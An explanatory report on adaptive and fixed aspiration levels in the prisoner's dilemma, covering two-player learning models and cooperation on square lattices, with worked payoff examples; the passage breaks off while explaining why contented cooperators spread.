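# Adaptive aspiration levels and cooperation in networked games

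## What is an aspiration level, and how is a game played on a network?

In evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread through a population, an aspiration level is the payoff that a player counts as good enough. A player keeps its strategy if it earns at least that much and tries to change if it earns less. The aspiration level is fixed in some models, while in others it rises after good rounds and falls after bad ones. Researchers have mostly studied aspiration levels in social dilemmas, where each individual gains by exploiting the others although everyone would do better if all cooperated. They often place the players on a network, where each one plays only with its neighbours, and measure how many still cooperate once the simulation has settled.

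### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows what the other will do. There are four possible payoffs:

| Own choice | Other player's choice | Own payoff | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R (reward) | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S (sucker's payoff) | 0 |
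| Defect | Cooperate | T (temptation) | b |
| Defect | Defect | P (punishment) | 0 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting earns T instead of R against a cooperator, and P instead of S against a defector, so it is better whatever the other player does. Yet two defectors earn P each, when they could have earned R each by cooperating. Many authors add the condition 2R > T + S, so that steady mutual cooperation earns a pair more than taking turns exploiting each other.

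Most studies of the game on lattices use a simplified version that goes back to work by Martin Nowak and Robert May in the early 1990s. It sets R = 1 and P = S = 0, which leaves the temptation b, usually between 1 and 2, as the only value to vary. This version is usually called the *weak* prisoner's dilemma (*Collective behavior and evolutionary games*, 2013) because P is no longer greater than S, so a player facing a defector gets nothing whether it cooperates or defects.

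This removes part of the original dilemma, since cooperating with a defector now pays the same as defecting against one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, argue that the weak game still captures the essential dilemma. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, tried S = −0.01 and got almost the same results as with S = 0. This suggests that the results don't depend on S being exactly zero, but the penalty was too small to show what a much lower sucker's payoff would do.

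### Four neighbours on a square lattice

A network consists of nodes, here the players, and links between them. The simplest network in common use is the square lattice, a grid on which each player has four neighbours: above, below, left and right. Simulations usually join opposite edges of the grid so that no player is on a border. Shi and colleagues used a 100 by 100 grid with 10,000 players.

In each round a player plays the game once with each neighbour and adds up the four payoffs. It has a single strategy for all of them. It can't cooperate with the neighbour on its left while punishing the one on its right, and it has no memory of who did what. In the weak game the total then depends on only two things, the player's own strategy and the number n of neighbours who cooperate:

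| Cooperating neighbours (n) | Cooperator's total (n) | Defector's total (nb) | Defector's total if b = 1.2 | Defector's total if b = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | b | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2b | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3b | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4b | 4.8 | 6.8 |

The defector earns more in any row with at least one cooperating neighbour. Cooperators can compete only because the two kinds of player tend to have different numbers of cooperating neighbours. On a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector facing it has one and earns b. A lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns 4b, and each of its neighbours earns 3. If one of those neighbours also defects, each of the two defectors earns only 3b. Defectors therefore reduce their own payoffs as defection spreads, while cooperators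 in a cluster raise one another's. Nowak and May observed such clusters forming on a square lattice in 1992, and the effect is now called network reciprocity.

### Satisficing

The table gives a player's payoff but not how the player responds to it. In much of economics, the player would look for the best available reply. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed a less demanding standard in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. In his example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. That price is the seller's aspiration level, the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory offers. One could object that a rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000 even if both are satisfactory. Part of Simon's reply was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

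Simon (1978) explained in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that he had named this way of choosing *satisficing*. A person who satisfices stops searching at the first option that meets their aspiration. Simon credited the idea to psychological theories of aspiration levels, including Kurt Lewin's, and reported psychologists' finding that aspirations rise in an environment with many good alternatives and fall in a harsher one.

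Each round, a satisficing player on a lattice is satisfied if its payoff is at least its aspiration. The player doesn't need to know the payoff table or what the other strategy would have earned. How hard an aspiration is to meet can depend on the player's strategy and on the temptation, b. If the aspiration is 1.6, a cooperator needs two cooperating neighbours to be satisfied, because one gives it only 1. A defector also needs two if b is 1.2, but only one if b is 1.7.

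In Simon's example, the offers don't depend on how the house seller reacts to them. On a lattice, however, a player's payoffs come from the neighbours' choices, and the neighbours apply the same test to their own payoffs, which depend in part on that player, so one player's dissatisfaction can lower the payoffs of four others.

### Copying and switching

Dissatisfied players can react in two quite different ways, and it matters a good deal which one a model uses. Under *win-stay-lose-learn*, the rule of Liu and colleagues, a dissatisfied player picks one of its neighbours at random and considers copying that neighbour's strategy. Under *win-stay-lose-shift* it goes over to the opposite strategy without looking at anyone. (Pavlov, a well-known strategy for the two-player game, is win-stay-lose-shift with a fixed aspiration between P and R.)

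Copying can never bring back a strategy that has died out. If all 10,000 players defect, there is no cooperator left to copy, so they keep defecting however dissatisfied they are. Szabó and Fáth (2007) call such rules *non-innovative* in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a long review of the field. Switching is innovative because cooperation reappears in the next round, even in a population made up entirely of dissatisfied defectors.

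The difference also appears locally, well before a strategy has died out. Shi and colleagues give the example of a defector with four defecting neighbours. It earns 0, so any positive aspiration level leaves it dissatisfied, but it can only copy other defectors, so it keeps defecting. Under win-stay-lose-shift, it would switch to cooperating.

The more realistic reaction depends on what the players represent. Amaral, Wardil and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas*, treat copying as the natural model of biological reproduction, in which an extinct type can return only through mutation. They prefer switching for people, who can try a behaviour that nobody around them shows.

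A dissatisfied player who has picked a neighbour doesn't always copy it. The usual formula for the probability of copying is

1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff) / K])

where K, a positive number, is the noise. The lattice studies take this formula from Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, a paper of 1998. When the two payoffs are equal the probability is one half. It climbs towards 1 as the neighbour's lead grows and sinks towards 0 as the neighbour falls behind.

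K sets how large a payoff difference must be to nearly determine whether a player copies its neighbour. As K approaches 0, the player always copies a neighbour that earned more and never copies one that earned less. With a very large K, the choice is close to a coin toss. Both Liu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues set K = 0.1. At that value, a player with a payoff of 2 almost certainly copies a neighbour with 3, while a player with 3 copies a neighbour with 2 about once in 22,000 tries. Mistakes are more common when the payoffs are closer. If b is 1.2, a cooperator earning 1 copies a defector earning 1.2 with probability 0.88, and the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.12. The noise can represent faulty information about payoffs or plain error.

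The aspiration determines whether a player reconsiders, and the comparison with the neighbour determines what the player then does. Without the aspiration test, everybody reconsiders in every round, as in the older copying model. That model is the baseline for judging what aspirations might add. Liu and colleagues found that cooperators survive in it only when b is below 1.05.

Szabó and Tőke reported that cooperators survive up to a b of about 1.85 at the same noise level. Their players also play a game against themselves, which gives each cooperator an extra 1 per round and each defector nothing. This probably accounts for most of the difference between the two results. Thresholds from models with self-play don't carry over to models without it.

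### How an aspiration adapts

An aspiration level that responds to experience needs a rule for its movement. The common one closes a constant share of the gap between payoff and aspiration in each round:

A(t+1) = A(t) + h[payoff(t) − A(t)]

Here A(t) is the aspiration in round t, and h, the adaptation rate, lies between 0 and 1. A player with an aspiration of 1.6 who earns 3 has a gap of 1.4. With h = 0.01, its aspiration rises by a hundredth of that gap, to 1.6 + 0.014 = 1.614. If it keeps earning 3, the next value is about 1.628. The steps get smaller as the gap closes, and half the gap is gone after 69 rounds. The aspiration is therefore a running average of past payoffs that gives more weight to recent rounds.

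When h = 0, the aspiration never changes, which is the fixed-aspiration model. When h = 1, the aspiration equals the last payoff, so the player checks whether it did at least as well as in the previous round. Shi and colleagues, who write the rate as *a*, chose 0.01 because they reasoned that a person's aspiration shouldn't change too drastically. They ran each simulation for 100,000 rounds, which is long enough for aspirations to change a lot even at this slow rate.

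Simon had described the same tendency only in words, and he thought aspirations probably rise and fall at different speeds. In the formula, they adjust at the same speed in both directions.

If a player's payoff stays constant, its aspiration approaches that payoff but, for any h below 1, never reaches it. A satisfied player therefore stays satisfied as long as its payoff doesn't change. Only a drop in payoff can make it dissatisfied, and the size of drop it can tolerate is its payoff minus its aspiration, or its *slack*. A long run of good rounds shrinks this slack.

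The rule above ties aspirations to a player's own past. Other models tie them to the player's neighbours. In the model of Amaral and colleagues, a player's aspiration is the average payoff of its neighbours. Their model also replaces the strict satisfaction test with a probability of switching, which follows the same curve as the copying probability but with the aspiration in place of the neighbour's payoff. A player whose payoff equals its aspiration therefore switches half the time.

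Papers state aspirations on different scales. This report gives them as a total payoff from four neighbours, as in the table above. Liu and colleagues state theirs per neighbour and multiply by the number of neighbours before comparing them with payoffs, so their 0.4 is 1.6 here and their 0.6 is 2.4. Their highest setting, 2.0, becomes 8, which no player can reach while b is below 2, because even a defector among four cooperators earns only 4b. At that setting everyone always reconsiders, as in the older model.

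### Cure or intolerance

Adaptation might help cooperation by lowering aspirations that cooperators cannot meet. No cooperator on the lattice can earn more than 4, so a fixed aspiration of 5 leaves every cooperator permanently dissatisfied, even when everyone cooperates. An aspiration that starts at 5 and adapts with h = 0.01 falls below 4 after 69 rounds if the player earns 3 a round. From then on, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours is satisfied and keeps cooperating. Simon expected falling aspirations to have this effect, making outcomes satisfactory where none had been before.

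The same formula can also raise aspirations. A cooperator in the middle of a cluster earns 4 a round. If its aspiration starts at 1.6, its slack is 2.4, and two of its neighbours could defect without making it dissatisfied. After 88 rounds of earning 4, its aspiration has passed 3, and a single defecting neighbour is enough to make it dissatisfied. Shi and colleagues saw cooperation on the lattice collapse once aspirations had risen in this way. Adaptation can therefore help cooperation by lowering the aspirations of players who want too much, or harm it by making contented players intolerant of the occasional defector, and the open question is which effect is larger.

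## Can two players with adaptive aspirations learn to cooperate?

The effect of a changing aspiration is much easier to follow with two players than on a lattice, because each player's payoff depends on a single partner. The models agree fairly well that a pair can learn to cooperate if aspirations adapt slowly and something, such as a mistaken action, occasionally disturbs the players. Fast adaptation usually prevents cooperation, and without any disturbance, players who start with low aspirations can get stuck defecting.

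### Five kinds of fixed aspiration

A useful starting case is a player whose aspiration level, A, is fixed and who always switches action when dissatisfied. The player's behaviour then depends only on which of the four payoffs meet the aspiration. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2012) sorts such players into five strategies, according to where A lies among S, P, R and T. The table shows each strategy's payoff per round against a copy of itself in a very long game with rare errors, in which a player takes the opposite of its intended action. The last column uses the payoffs from the paper's simulations: T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0.

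| Aspiration (A) | Satisfying payoffs | Average against a copy of itself | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below S | T, R, P, S | (T + R + P + S)/4 | 2.75 |
| Between S and P | T, R, P | P | 2 |
| Between P and R (Pavlov) | T, R | R | 4 |
| Between R and T | T | (R + P)/2 | 3 |
| Above T | None | (T + R + P + S)/4 | 2.75 |

A player with an aspiration below S is satisfied with any payoff, so it repeats its last move, even if that move was a mistake. Over a long game, it cooperates half the time, regardless of what its partner does.

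If A lies between S and P, only the sucker's payoff makes the player switch. Two such players can cooperate for a while, since R satisfies both. But when one defects by mistake, the other earns S and switches to defection. Both then earn P, which satisfies them, so they keep defecting. If one later cooperates by mistake, that player earns S and returns to defection.

Players with aspirations above R are dissatisfied with mutual cooperation, so both defect, and mutual defection then sends both back to cooperation. With A between R and T, a pair spends half its rounds in mutual cooperation and half in mutual defection. With A above T, a player switches after every round, whatever the outcome.

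Only a Pavlov player, whose A lies between P and R, is satisfied by mutual cooperation but not by mutual defection. Suppose two Pavlov players, X and Y, are cooperating when X defects by mistake. X earns 5 and keeps defecting, while Y earns 0 and switches to defection. In the next round both earn 2, are dissatisfied and switch to cooperation. They are therefore cooperating again two rounds after the mistake, although neither knows who made it.

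Pavlov does badly against a player who always defects. It cooperates and earns 0, switches to defection and earns 2, then returns to cooperation because 2 is still below its aspiration level. With the payoffs in the table, it averages 1 per round, half of what it would get by always defecting, while the defector averages 3.5. Masuda and Nakamura (2011), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, describe this as a known weakness of the strategy.

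A population of Pavlov players can still keep defectors out, because Pavlov players earn 4 from one another and a defector averages only 3.5 against them. In general, a defector averages (T + P)/2 against Pavlov, so it does worse than the Pavlov players as long as T + P is less than 2R. Masuda and Nakamura mostly use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which makes T + P equal to 2R.

### Learning to live with a defector

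An adaptive aspiration can fix Pavlov's problem with unconditional defectors. Suppose a player with an aspiration of 2.25 and an adaptation rate of h = 0.3 faces a permanent defector under Masuda and Nakamura's payoffs. The player cooperates and earns 0, so its aspiration falls to 1.58. It then defects and earns 1, which is still below its aspiration, so its aspiration falls to 1.40 and it switches back to cooperation. It earns 0 again, and its aspiration falls to 0.98. The next time it defects, the payoff of 1 exceeds its aspiration, so it keeps defecting. In Masuda and Nakamura's simulations, adaptive players with this h earned about 1 per round against unconditional defectors, the most any player can earn against them.

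Two adaptive players can become content with mutual defection in the same way. If both defect while their aspirations are below P, both are satisfied. Their aspirations rise towards P but can't pass it while P is all they earn, so neither player has a reason to try anything else.

Tanabe and Masuda simulated this with h = 0.1 and no errors, starting every player with defection. A pair with initial aspirations of −1 and −0.5 defected forever, and both aspirations settled at 2, the payoff for mutual defection. A pair that began at 2.5 and 3 cooperated from the second round, because both players were dissatisfied with their first payoff of 2. Even a pair that began at 5.5 and 6, both above the highest possible payoff, eventually learned to cooperate. They kept switching actions until their aspirations had fallen enough for a payoff of 4 to satisfy both.

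At least in this model, players who start out wanting too much do better than players who start out wanting too little. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) describes a similar pattern for an algorithm in which a dissatisfied player picks its next action at random. In a social dilemma with many players and many possible actions, the algorithm finds an efficient outcome if everyone's starting aspiration is high enough. Crandall and Goodrich then added a mechanism that occasionally moves an aspiration to a level associated with high payoffs, which removed the dependence on the starting point in most of the games they considered.

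### A theorem about slow adaptation

The idea of disturbing aspirations at random goes back to *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998). In its model, a player switches action only if its last payoff was below its aspiration, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. The aspiration follows the player's payoffs but also *trembles* with a small probability in each round, jumping to a random value near its current level. Karandikar and colleagues proved that both players cooperate most of the time in the long run if aspirations adapt slowly enough and trembles are rare enough. They studied games of coordination and common interest as well as the prisoner's dilemma.

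This may seem odd, since defecting always earns a player more in a single round. *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994), an earlier paper by two of the same economists and a colleague, had already given most of the explanation. Suppose a pair has cooperated for so long that both aspirations are near R, and X then tries defecting. X earns more than it aspired to, so it becomes more likely to defect again. Y earns much less than it aspired to, so it becomes more likely to defect too, which an observer might mistake for deliberate punishment. Once both defect, both earn well below their aspirations and tend to go back to cooperating, so X's gain doesn't last long enough for X to learn that defection is worthwhile.

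Slow adaptation matters because aspirations are still near R when both players start defecting. Mutual defection would satisfy the players only if their aspirations fell all the way to P, and a few bad rounds can't lower them that far if h is small.

Mutual defection is easier to disrupt. After a long spell of it, both aspirations are near P, so even a small upward tremble makes a player dissatisfied, and that player may try cooperating. It earns only S, but its partner earns T, which lifts the partner's aspiration above P too. If the first player returns to defection before its own aspiration has fallen below P, then P satisfies neither player. Eventually they may switch to cooperation in the same round, and R satisfies them both. A single tremble can therefore be enough to end mutual defection, while ending mutual cooperation for good takes an unlikely combination of events. This is only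 a sketch of the reasoning, but it explains why rare trembles favour cooperation even though they can occur in either state.

The theorem only describes the long run, which can take many rounds to arrive when trembles are rare. If an aspiration trembles once in a thousand rounds on average, a pair that has settled into defection could easily defect for hundreds of rounds before a tremble occurs. The result also relies on *inertia*, meaning that a dissatisfied player has some chance of repeating its action. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, point out that results of this kind don't carry over to learning models without inertia.

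Starting aspirations still matter in some models with slow adaptation. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001) derived general conditions for the outcomes two learners can settle on. In the prisoner's dilemma, these conditions allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, each from its own range of starting aspirations.

The same two players also have to keep meeting. Bendor and colleagues noted in their 1994 paper that in a large population with random pairings, X could defect against a new cooperator each time. The victim's reaction would affect somebody else, and X would keep its gain.

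### What goes wrong when aspirations adapt too fast

At h = 1, a player compares its payoff with the one from the previous round. In *The efficiency of adapting aspiration levels*, Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1999) studied this rule and the opposite extreme, where the aspiration adapts extremely slowly. According to Masuda and Nakamura's summary, mutual cooperation is difficult at h = 1, but a tiny h produces it as long as T is not too large.

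One mistake is enough to show the difficulty at h = 1. X and Y have been cooperating, and X defects by accident:

1. X earns T, an improvement on R, and keeps defecting. Y drops from R to S and switches to defection.
2. Both earn P. For X this is worse than T, so it switches to cooperation. For Y it is better than S, so Y keeps defecting.
3. X earns S and switches back to defection. Y earns T and keeps defecting.
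4. Both earn P again, but now X is satisfied and Y is not, so Y is the one who tries cooperating.

From here, both players defect in every second round, and in the rounds between they take turns exploiting each other. They never cooperate at the same time unless there is another mistake. With T = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, each averages 2.25 per round, compared with 4 under steady cooperation. Pavlov recovers from the same mistake because mutual defection disappoints both players at once. At h = 1, the victim has just earned so little that P looks like an improvement, so only the exploiter is disappointed.

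With a tiny h, the players behave like Pavlov for long stretches, so they recover from mistakes much better. The limit on T probably comes from how a mistake changes the aspiration of the player who makes it. If player X defects by mistake when its aspiration is about R, it earns T and then P before cooperation resumes. When h is very small, these two payoffs change X's aspiration by about h(T + P − 2R). If T + P is less than 2R, the aspiration ends up slightly below R, and mutual cooperation satisfies X. If T + P is more than 2R, the aspiration ends up above R. X is then dissatisfied with mutual cooperation and defects on purpose, which again earns it T and then P and keeps its aspiration high. The same threshold, T + P = 2R, determines whether an unconditional defector can outperform a group of Pavlov players.

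Posch and colleagues analyzed games with two players and two actions and concluded that, in a large variety of social interactions, rules based only on a player's own payoff can't be sufficient for an efficient outcome. A rule's success in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence of how it performs in other games. Their conclusion is consistent with the theorem of Karandikar and colleagues, which requires slow adaptation and trembles and covers a smaller set of games.

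### Bush–Mosteller learning

So far a payoff has been either good enough or not. In Bush–Mosteller learning, named after two psychologists who studied learning in the 1950s, the size of the difference matters too. A player has a probability of cooperating, and each payoff makes the action it has just taken more or less likely. If q is the probability of that action, and s measures how satisfied the player is on a scale from −1 to 1, the new probability is

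q + (1 − q)s if s is zero or positive

q + qs if s is negative

With q = 0.5, the probability of repeating the action rises to 0.75 if s = 0.5 and falls to 0.25 if s = −0.5. Win-stay-lose-shift is the extreme case, in which the player is certain to repeat the action at s = 1 and certain to switch at s = −1.

The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache used a version of this rule in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002). Their s is the gap between payoff and aspiration, divided by the largest gap any payoff could produce and multiplied by a learning rate between 0 and 1.

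Izquierdo and colleagues replicated this model with a fixed aspiration of 2 and payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If both players are certain to cooperate, they keep cooperating, since the payoff of 3 exceeds their aspiration. A second, much less cooperative state also attracts them, in which each cooperates with probability 0.37. Successes and failures cancel out there on average, so the players tend to stay near it, but a run of mutual cooperation can move them away. At a learning rate of 0.5, three such rounds in a row raise the probability from 0.37 to 0.73. The chance of this streak is only about 1 in 60 at any given moment, but it is likely to happen eventually in a long game. Flache and Macy recount that Macy had named this process *stochastic collusion*.

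The lucky streak only works if the aspiration is in the right range, and Macy and Flache found that adaptive aspirations didn't settle there. They called the adaptation of aspirations *habituation*, because players get used to what they receive. This could be harmful because reinforcement in the formula depends on the gap between the payoff and the aspiration. As the aspiration approaches R, mutual cooperation hardly reinforces anything, while one round with the sucker's payoff still has its full negative effect. Players may therefore never form a firm habit of cooperating if they get used to the payoff from cooperation too early.

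Masuda and Nakamura thought that the trouble lay in how weakly players react and not in adaptation as such. They kept the Bush–Mosteller equations but replaced the formula for s with

s = tanh[β(payoff − A)]

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and β is the player's sensitivity. With a large β, even a modest gap between payoff and aspiration brings s close to 1 or −1. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 0.5, has an aspiration of 2.25, and has just earned 3 from mutual cooperation. Under Macy and Flache's formula, with T = 5 and S = 0, its probability of cooperating rises to at most 0.64. Under the new formula with β = 3, it rises to 0.99, so the player is already cooperating almost every time by the time its aspiration adjusts to earning 3.

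In their simulations, two such players usually cooperated if β was above about 2.7 and h was small. This threshold applies to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Because β multiplies the payoffs, a game with larger payoffs would need a smaller β. Cooperation reached a high level within a hundred rounds. The results held up reasonably well even when players carried out the wrong action 10% of the time.

Masuda and Nakamura tested how slow adaptation has to be in a version of the game where a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. Cooperation became less common as the adaptation rate h rose, but the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for almost complete cooperation barely changed until h reached about 0.25. The favourable results for tiny h therefore extend to rates at which an aspiration closes half of any gap in two or three rounds, much faster than the rate of 0.01 in Shi and colleagues'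 lattice model.

Aspirations can also adapt too slowly. When h was very small, the cooperation level after 1,000 rounds depended heavily on the starting aspiration. Players who started between P and R did well because they were practically Pavlov players. Those who started elsewhere cooperated much less because their aspirations did not reach that range in time. This dependence disappeared when h was above roughly 0.03. The problem does not arise in the theorem of Karandikar and colleagues because it puts no limit on the number of rounds.

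Two of these learners needed similar, though not identical, parameters to cooperate. A player with h = 0.3 and β = 3 mostly cooperated with partners whose values were close to its own. It rarely cooperated with a partner that had a low β, which protected it from exploitation. With a partner that always cooperated, it learned to defect and earned more than 4.5 per round. Against tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last action, it earned only about 2.5, although steady cooperation would have earned it 3. This suggests that the learners have no preference for cooperating and learn to do it when their partner's reactions make defection disappointing.

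### Escaping from mutual defection

A pair whose aspirations are both below P never leaves mutual defection if nobody makes a mistake. Tanabe and Masuda worked out exactly when one mistake is enough to free them. The calculation assumes players who always switch when dissatisfied and who have defected for so long that both aspirations are just under P. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0 and h = 0.1, the escape looks like this:

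| Round | X's action and payoff | Y's action and payoff | X's new aspiration | Y's new aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 5 | Cooperates by mistake, 0 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 2 | Defects, 2 | Defects, 2 | 2.27 | 1.82 |
| 3 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, 5 | 2.04 | 2.14 |
| 4 | Defects, 2 | Defects, 2 | 2.04 | 2.12 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 4 | Cooperates, 4 | 2.23 | 2.31 |

Y's mistake gives X an unexpected payoff of 5, which raises X's aspiration above 2. The payoff of 2 in round 2 therefore no longer satisfies X, so X tries cooperating in round 3. This gives Y an unexpectedly high payoff and raises Y's aspiration above 2 as well. Both players are now dissatisfied with mutual defection, so they both switch to cooperation after round 4. From then on they behave like Pavlov players, and their aspirations climb towards 4.

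The critical moment is the end of round 3. X has just earned 0 for cooperating, and its aspiration has dropped from 2.27 to 2.04. If it had dropped below 2, X would have been content with mutual defection again. X's aspiration at this point is

P + h[(1 − h)²(T − P) − (P − S)]

The term with T − P is what remains of X's windfall from round 1 after two further rounds of adaptation, each of which shrinks it by a factor of 1 − h. The term P − S is the loss from the sucker's payoff in round 3, which is still fresh. X stays above P only if the remains of the windfall are larger than the loss, so the condition is

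(P − S)/(T − P) < (1 − h)²

Whenever X meets this condition, Y's aspiration is also above P, because Y received the same two payoffs in the opposite order and so got the higher one more recently.

For T = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, the left side is 2/3, and h must be below about 0.184. At h = 0.3, X's aspiration would end round 3 at 1.84, so X would be satisfied with mutual defection while Y was not. The two would then take turns cooperating alone, as they do at h = 1. Tanabe and Masuda proved that such a pair doesn't reach mutual cooperation unless one of them makes another mistake.

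The limit on h depends on the payoffs, so 0.184 doesn't apply to every game. With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, the left side is 1/4, and any h below 0.5 satisfies the condition. R doesn't appear in the condition because neither player earns it until the escape is complete.

A larger temptation T makes the escape easier because it increases the windfall. But it can destabilize a pair that already cooperates, because a large T can push a player's aspiration above R after a mistake. When adaptation is very slow, escape requires T to be more than 2P − S, and a stable return to cooperation after a mistake requires T to be less than 2R − P. With R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, T must be between 4 and 6 to meet both conditions. Tanabe and Masuda used T = 5, the middle of this range, so their results may make adaptive aspirations look slightly better than they are.

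The calculation also depends on P being greater than S. In the weak prisoner's dilemma the two are equal, so a player whose aspiration was just below P would be satisfied with S after cooperating by mistake, and would keep cooperating while its partner exploited it.

### Do learners take over a population?

Even if adaptive players can cooperate with one another, they might lose out to players with fixed aspirations. Tanabe and Masuda tested this with an evolving population of 500. In each generation, every player played 200 rounds against every other and made mistakes 2% of the time. Players passed on their starting aspiration and their h with small random changes, and more successful players tended to replace less successful ones. All players initially had an h of 0 and an aspiration below S, and all defected in the first round of each game.

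Without adaptation, this population doesn't reach cooperation. Its aspirations can evolve up to P but no higher. A lone Pavlov player among players satisfied with P keeps offering cooperation and mostly gets nothing for it. With Tanabe and Masuda's payoffs, it averages 1.6 per round, while the others earn 2 from each other.

Players can get around this obstacle by adapting their aspirations. Two players with a positive h can escape from mutual defection after a mistake, so they earn more with each other than non-learners do. A single learner lacks this advantage because it needs another learner to cooperate with. In five runs, the average h passed 0.1 after about 26,000 generations. Starting aspirations then rose slowly, since players who begin closer to P take less time to start behaving like Pavlov players. The average starting aspiration passed P after about 376,000 generations, though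 this varied widely between runs. Most of the population then cooperated from the second round of each game.

At this point, Pavlov players who started with a suitable aspiration had little need to change it, and h drifted up and down without much effect on anyone's payoff. When Tanabe and Masuda made learning reduce a player's payoff, h declined after cooperation had evolved. Biologists call this pattern the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps individuals find a useful behaviour and evolution later makes it innate.

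Cooperation doesn't always evolve. When the starting aspiration changed by smaller amounts in each generation, one run in five failed to get past P within two million generations. A high cost of learning also sometimes prevented cooperation from evolving. A complete absence of mistakes would prevent it too, but at an error rate of 10%, Pavlov players could no longer keep out players who were satisfied with mutual defection.

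Masuda and Nakamura tested their learners against a wider range of opponents. These opponents used *memory-one* strategies, such as Pavlov and tit-for-tat, which set the probability of cooperating according to what both players did in the previous round. One simulation had 256 of these strategies and another had 1,296, with equal numbers of players using each. Learners with h = 0.3 started as only 1% of the population but took over in both simulations. This is impressive for such a simple rule, but a population with equal numbers of every strategy contains many players who cooperate too readily, and the learners are good at exploiting them. Invading an established population of Pavlov players would be a harder test.

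In both evolutionary models, players also start afresh with each opponent. Tanabe and Masuda reset a player's aspiration and its tendency to cooperate at the beginning of every new pairing, so a bad experience with one partner never affects how it treats another. On a lattice, a player uses the same aspiration in all four games, so a bad experience with one neighbour can make it defect against the other three as well.

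## What do fixed aspirations do for cooperation on a network?

Even an aspiration that never changes can greatly increase cooperation on a network. It works best when dissatisfied players copy their neighbours and the aspiration lies in a middle range. When dissatisfied players switch to the other strategy on their own judgement, cooperation usually does less well, and some of it comes from players who are content with neither strategy and keep alternating between them. (In other models, dissatisfied players move away or drop a partner, but here they can only change strategy.)

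### Counting cooperating neighbours

Liu and colleagues gave every player on the lattice the same fixed aspiration A and started with equal numbers of randomly placed cooperators and defectors. Most of their results follow from how many cooperating neighbours each player has. With n such neighbours, a cooperator is dissatisfied when n is below A, and a defector is dissatisfied when nb is below A. Because n is a whole number, a small change in A or b usually doesn't change who is satisfied. Cooperation jumps where A passes a whole number or b passes A/n.

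| Aspiration (A) | Cooperating neighbours a cooperator needs | Cooperating neighbours a defector needs | Cooperation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 1.6 | 2 | 2 if b is below 1.6, otherwise 1 | About 0.7 for b up to 1.6 |
| 2.4 | 3 | 3 if b is below 1.2, otherwise 2 | Close to 1 for b up to 1.2 |
| 3.2 | 4 | 2 to 4, depending on b | Almost none |
| 8 | Impossible | Impossible | Almost none unless b is below 1.05 |

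At A = 0, everyone is satisfied and the starting mixture never changes. At A = 0.8, one cooperating neighbour is enough to satisfy anyone, so the only cooperators who reconsider are those with none, about 1 in 16 in a random half-and-half mixture. They copy the defectors around them, which lowers the cooperation level from 0.5 to 0.47. Strategies then stop changing, because the only dissatisfied players left are defectors whose neighbours all defect, and they have no cooperator to copy. More than 90% of the players are satisfied, but many of them are defectors exploiting a cooperating neighbour.

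When the aspiration is 1.6 and b is below 1.6, a defector with a single cooperating neighbour is dissatisfied and may copy that neighbour, which is how cooperation reaches about 0.7. Defectors with two or more cooperating neighbours earn at least 2b, so they are satisfied and don't change. Once b reaches 1.6, one cooperating neighbour is enough to satisfy a defector. The only dissatisfied defectors are then those with no cooperator to copy, so defectors can no longer become cooperators, while dissatisfied cooperators can still become defectors. Liu and colleagues found that cooperation and the share of satisfied players both drop sharply at this point.

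Raising the aspiration to 2.4 also makes defectors with two cooperating neighbours dissatisfied, provided that b is below 1.2. Cooperation then spreads across almost the whole lattice, and most players are satisfied. At 3.2 this benefit disappears, because a cooperator needs four cooperating neighbours to be satisfied. Every cooperator next to a defector is therefore dissatisfied, which makes the edge of every cluster vulnerable. The outcome is about the same as at A = 8, where every player always reconsiders.

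Unusually, raising the temptation b within each range in the table does little damage to cooperation until b is high enough for a defector to be satisfied with one fewer cooperating neighbour. The results held on larger lattices of up to 160,000 players, and when players updated their strategies one at a time instead of all at once.

### Why contented cooperators spread

A square block of four cooperators surrounded by defectors illustrates the mechanism. If A is 1.6 and b is 1.4, each cooperator earns 2 from its two cooperating neighbours and is satisfied. Each of the eight defectors bordering the block touches one cooperator, earns 1.4 and is dissatisfied.

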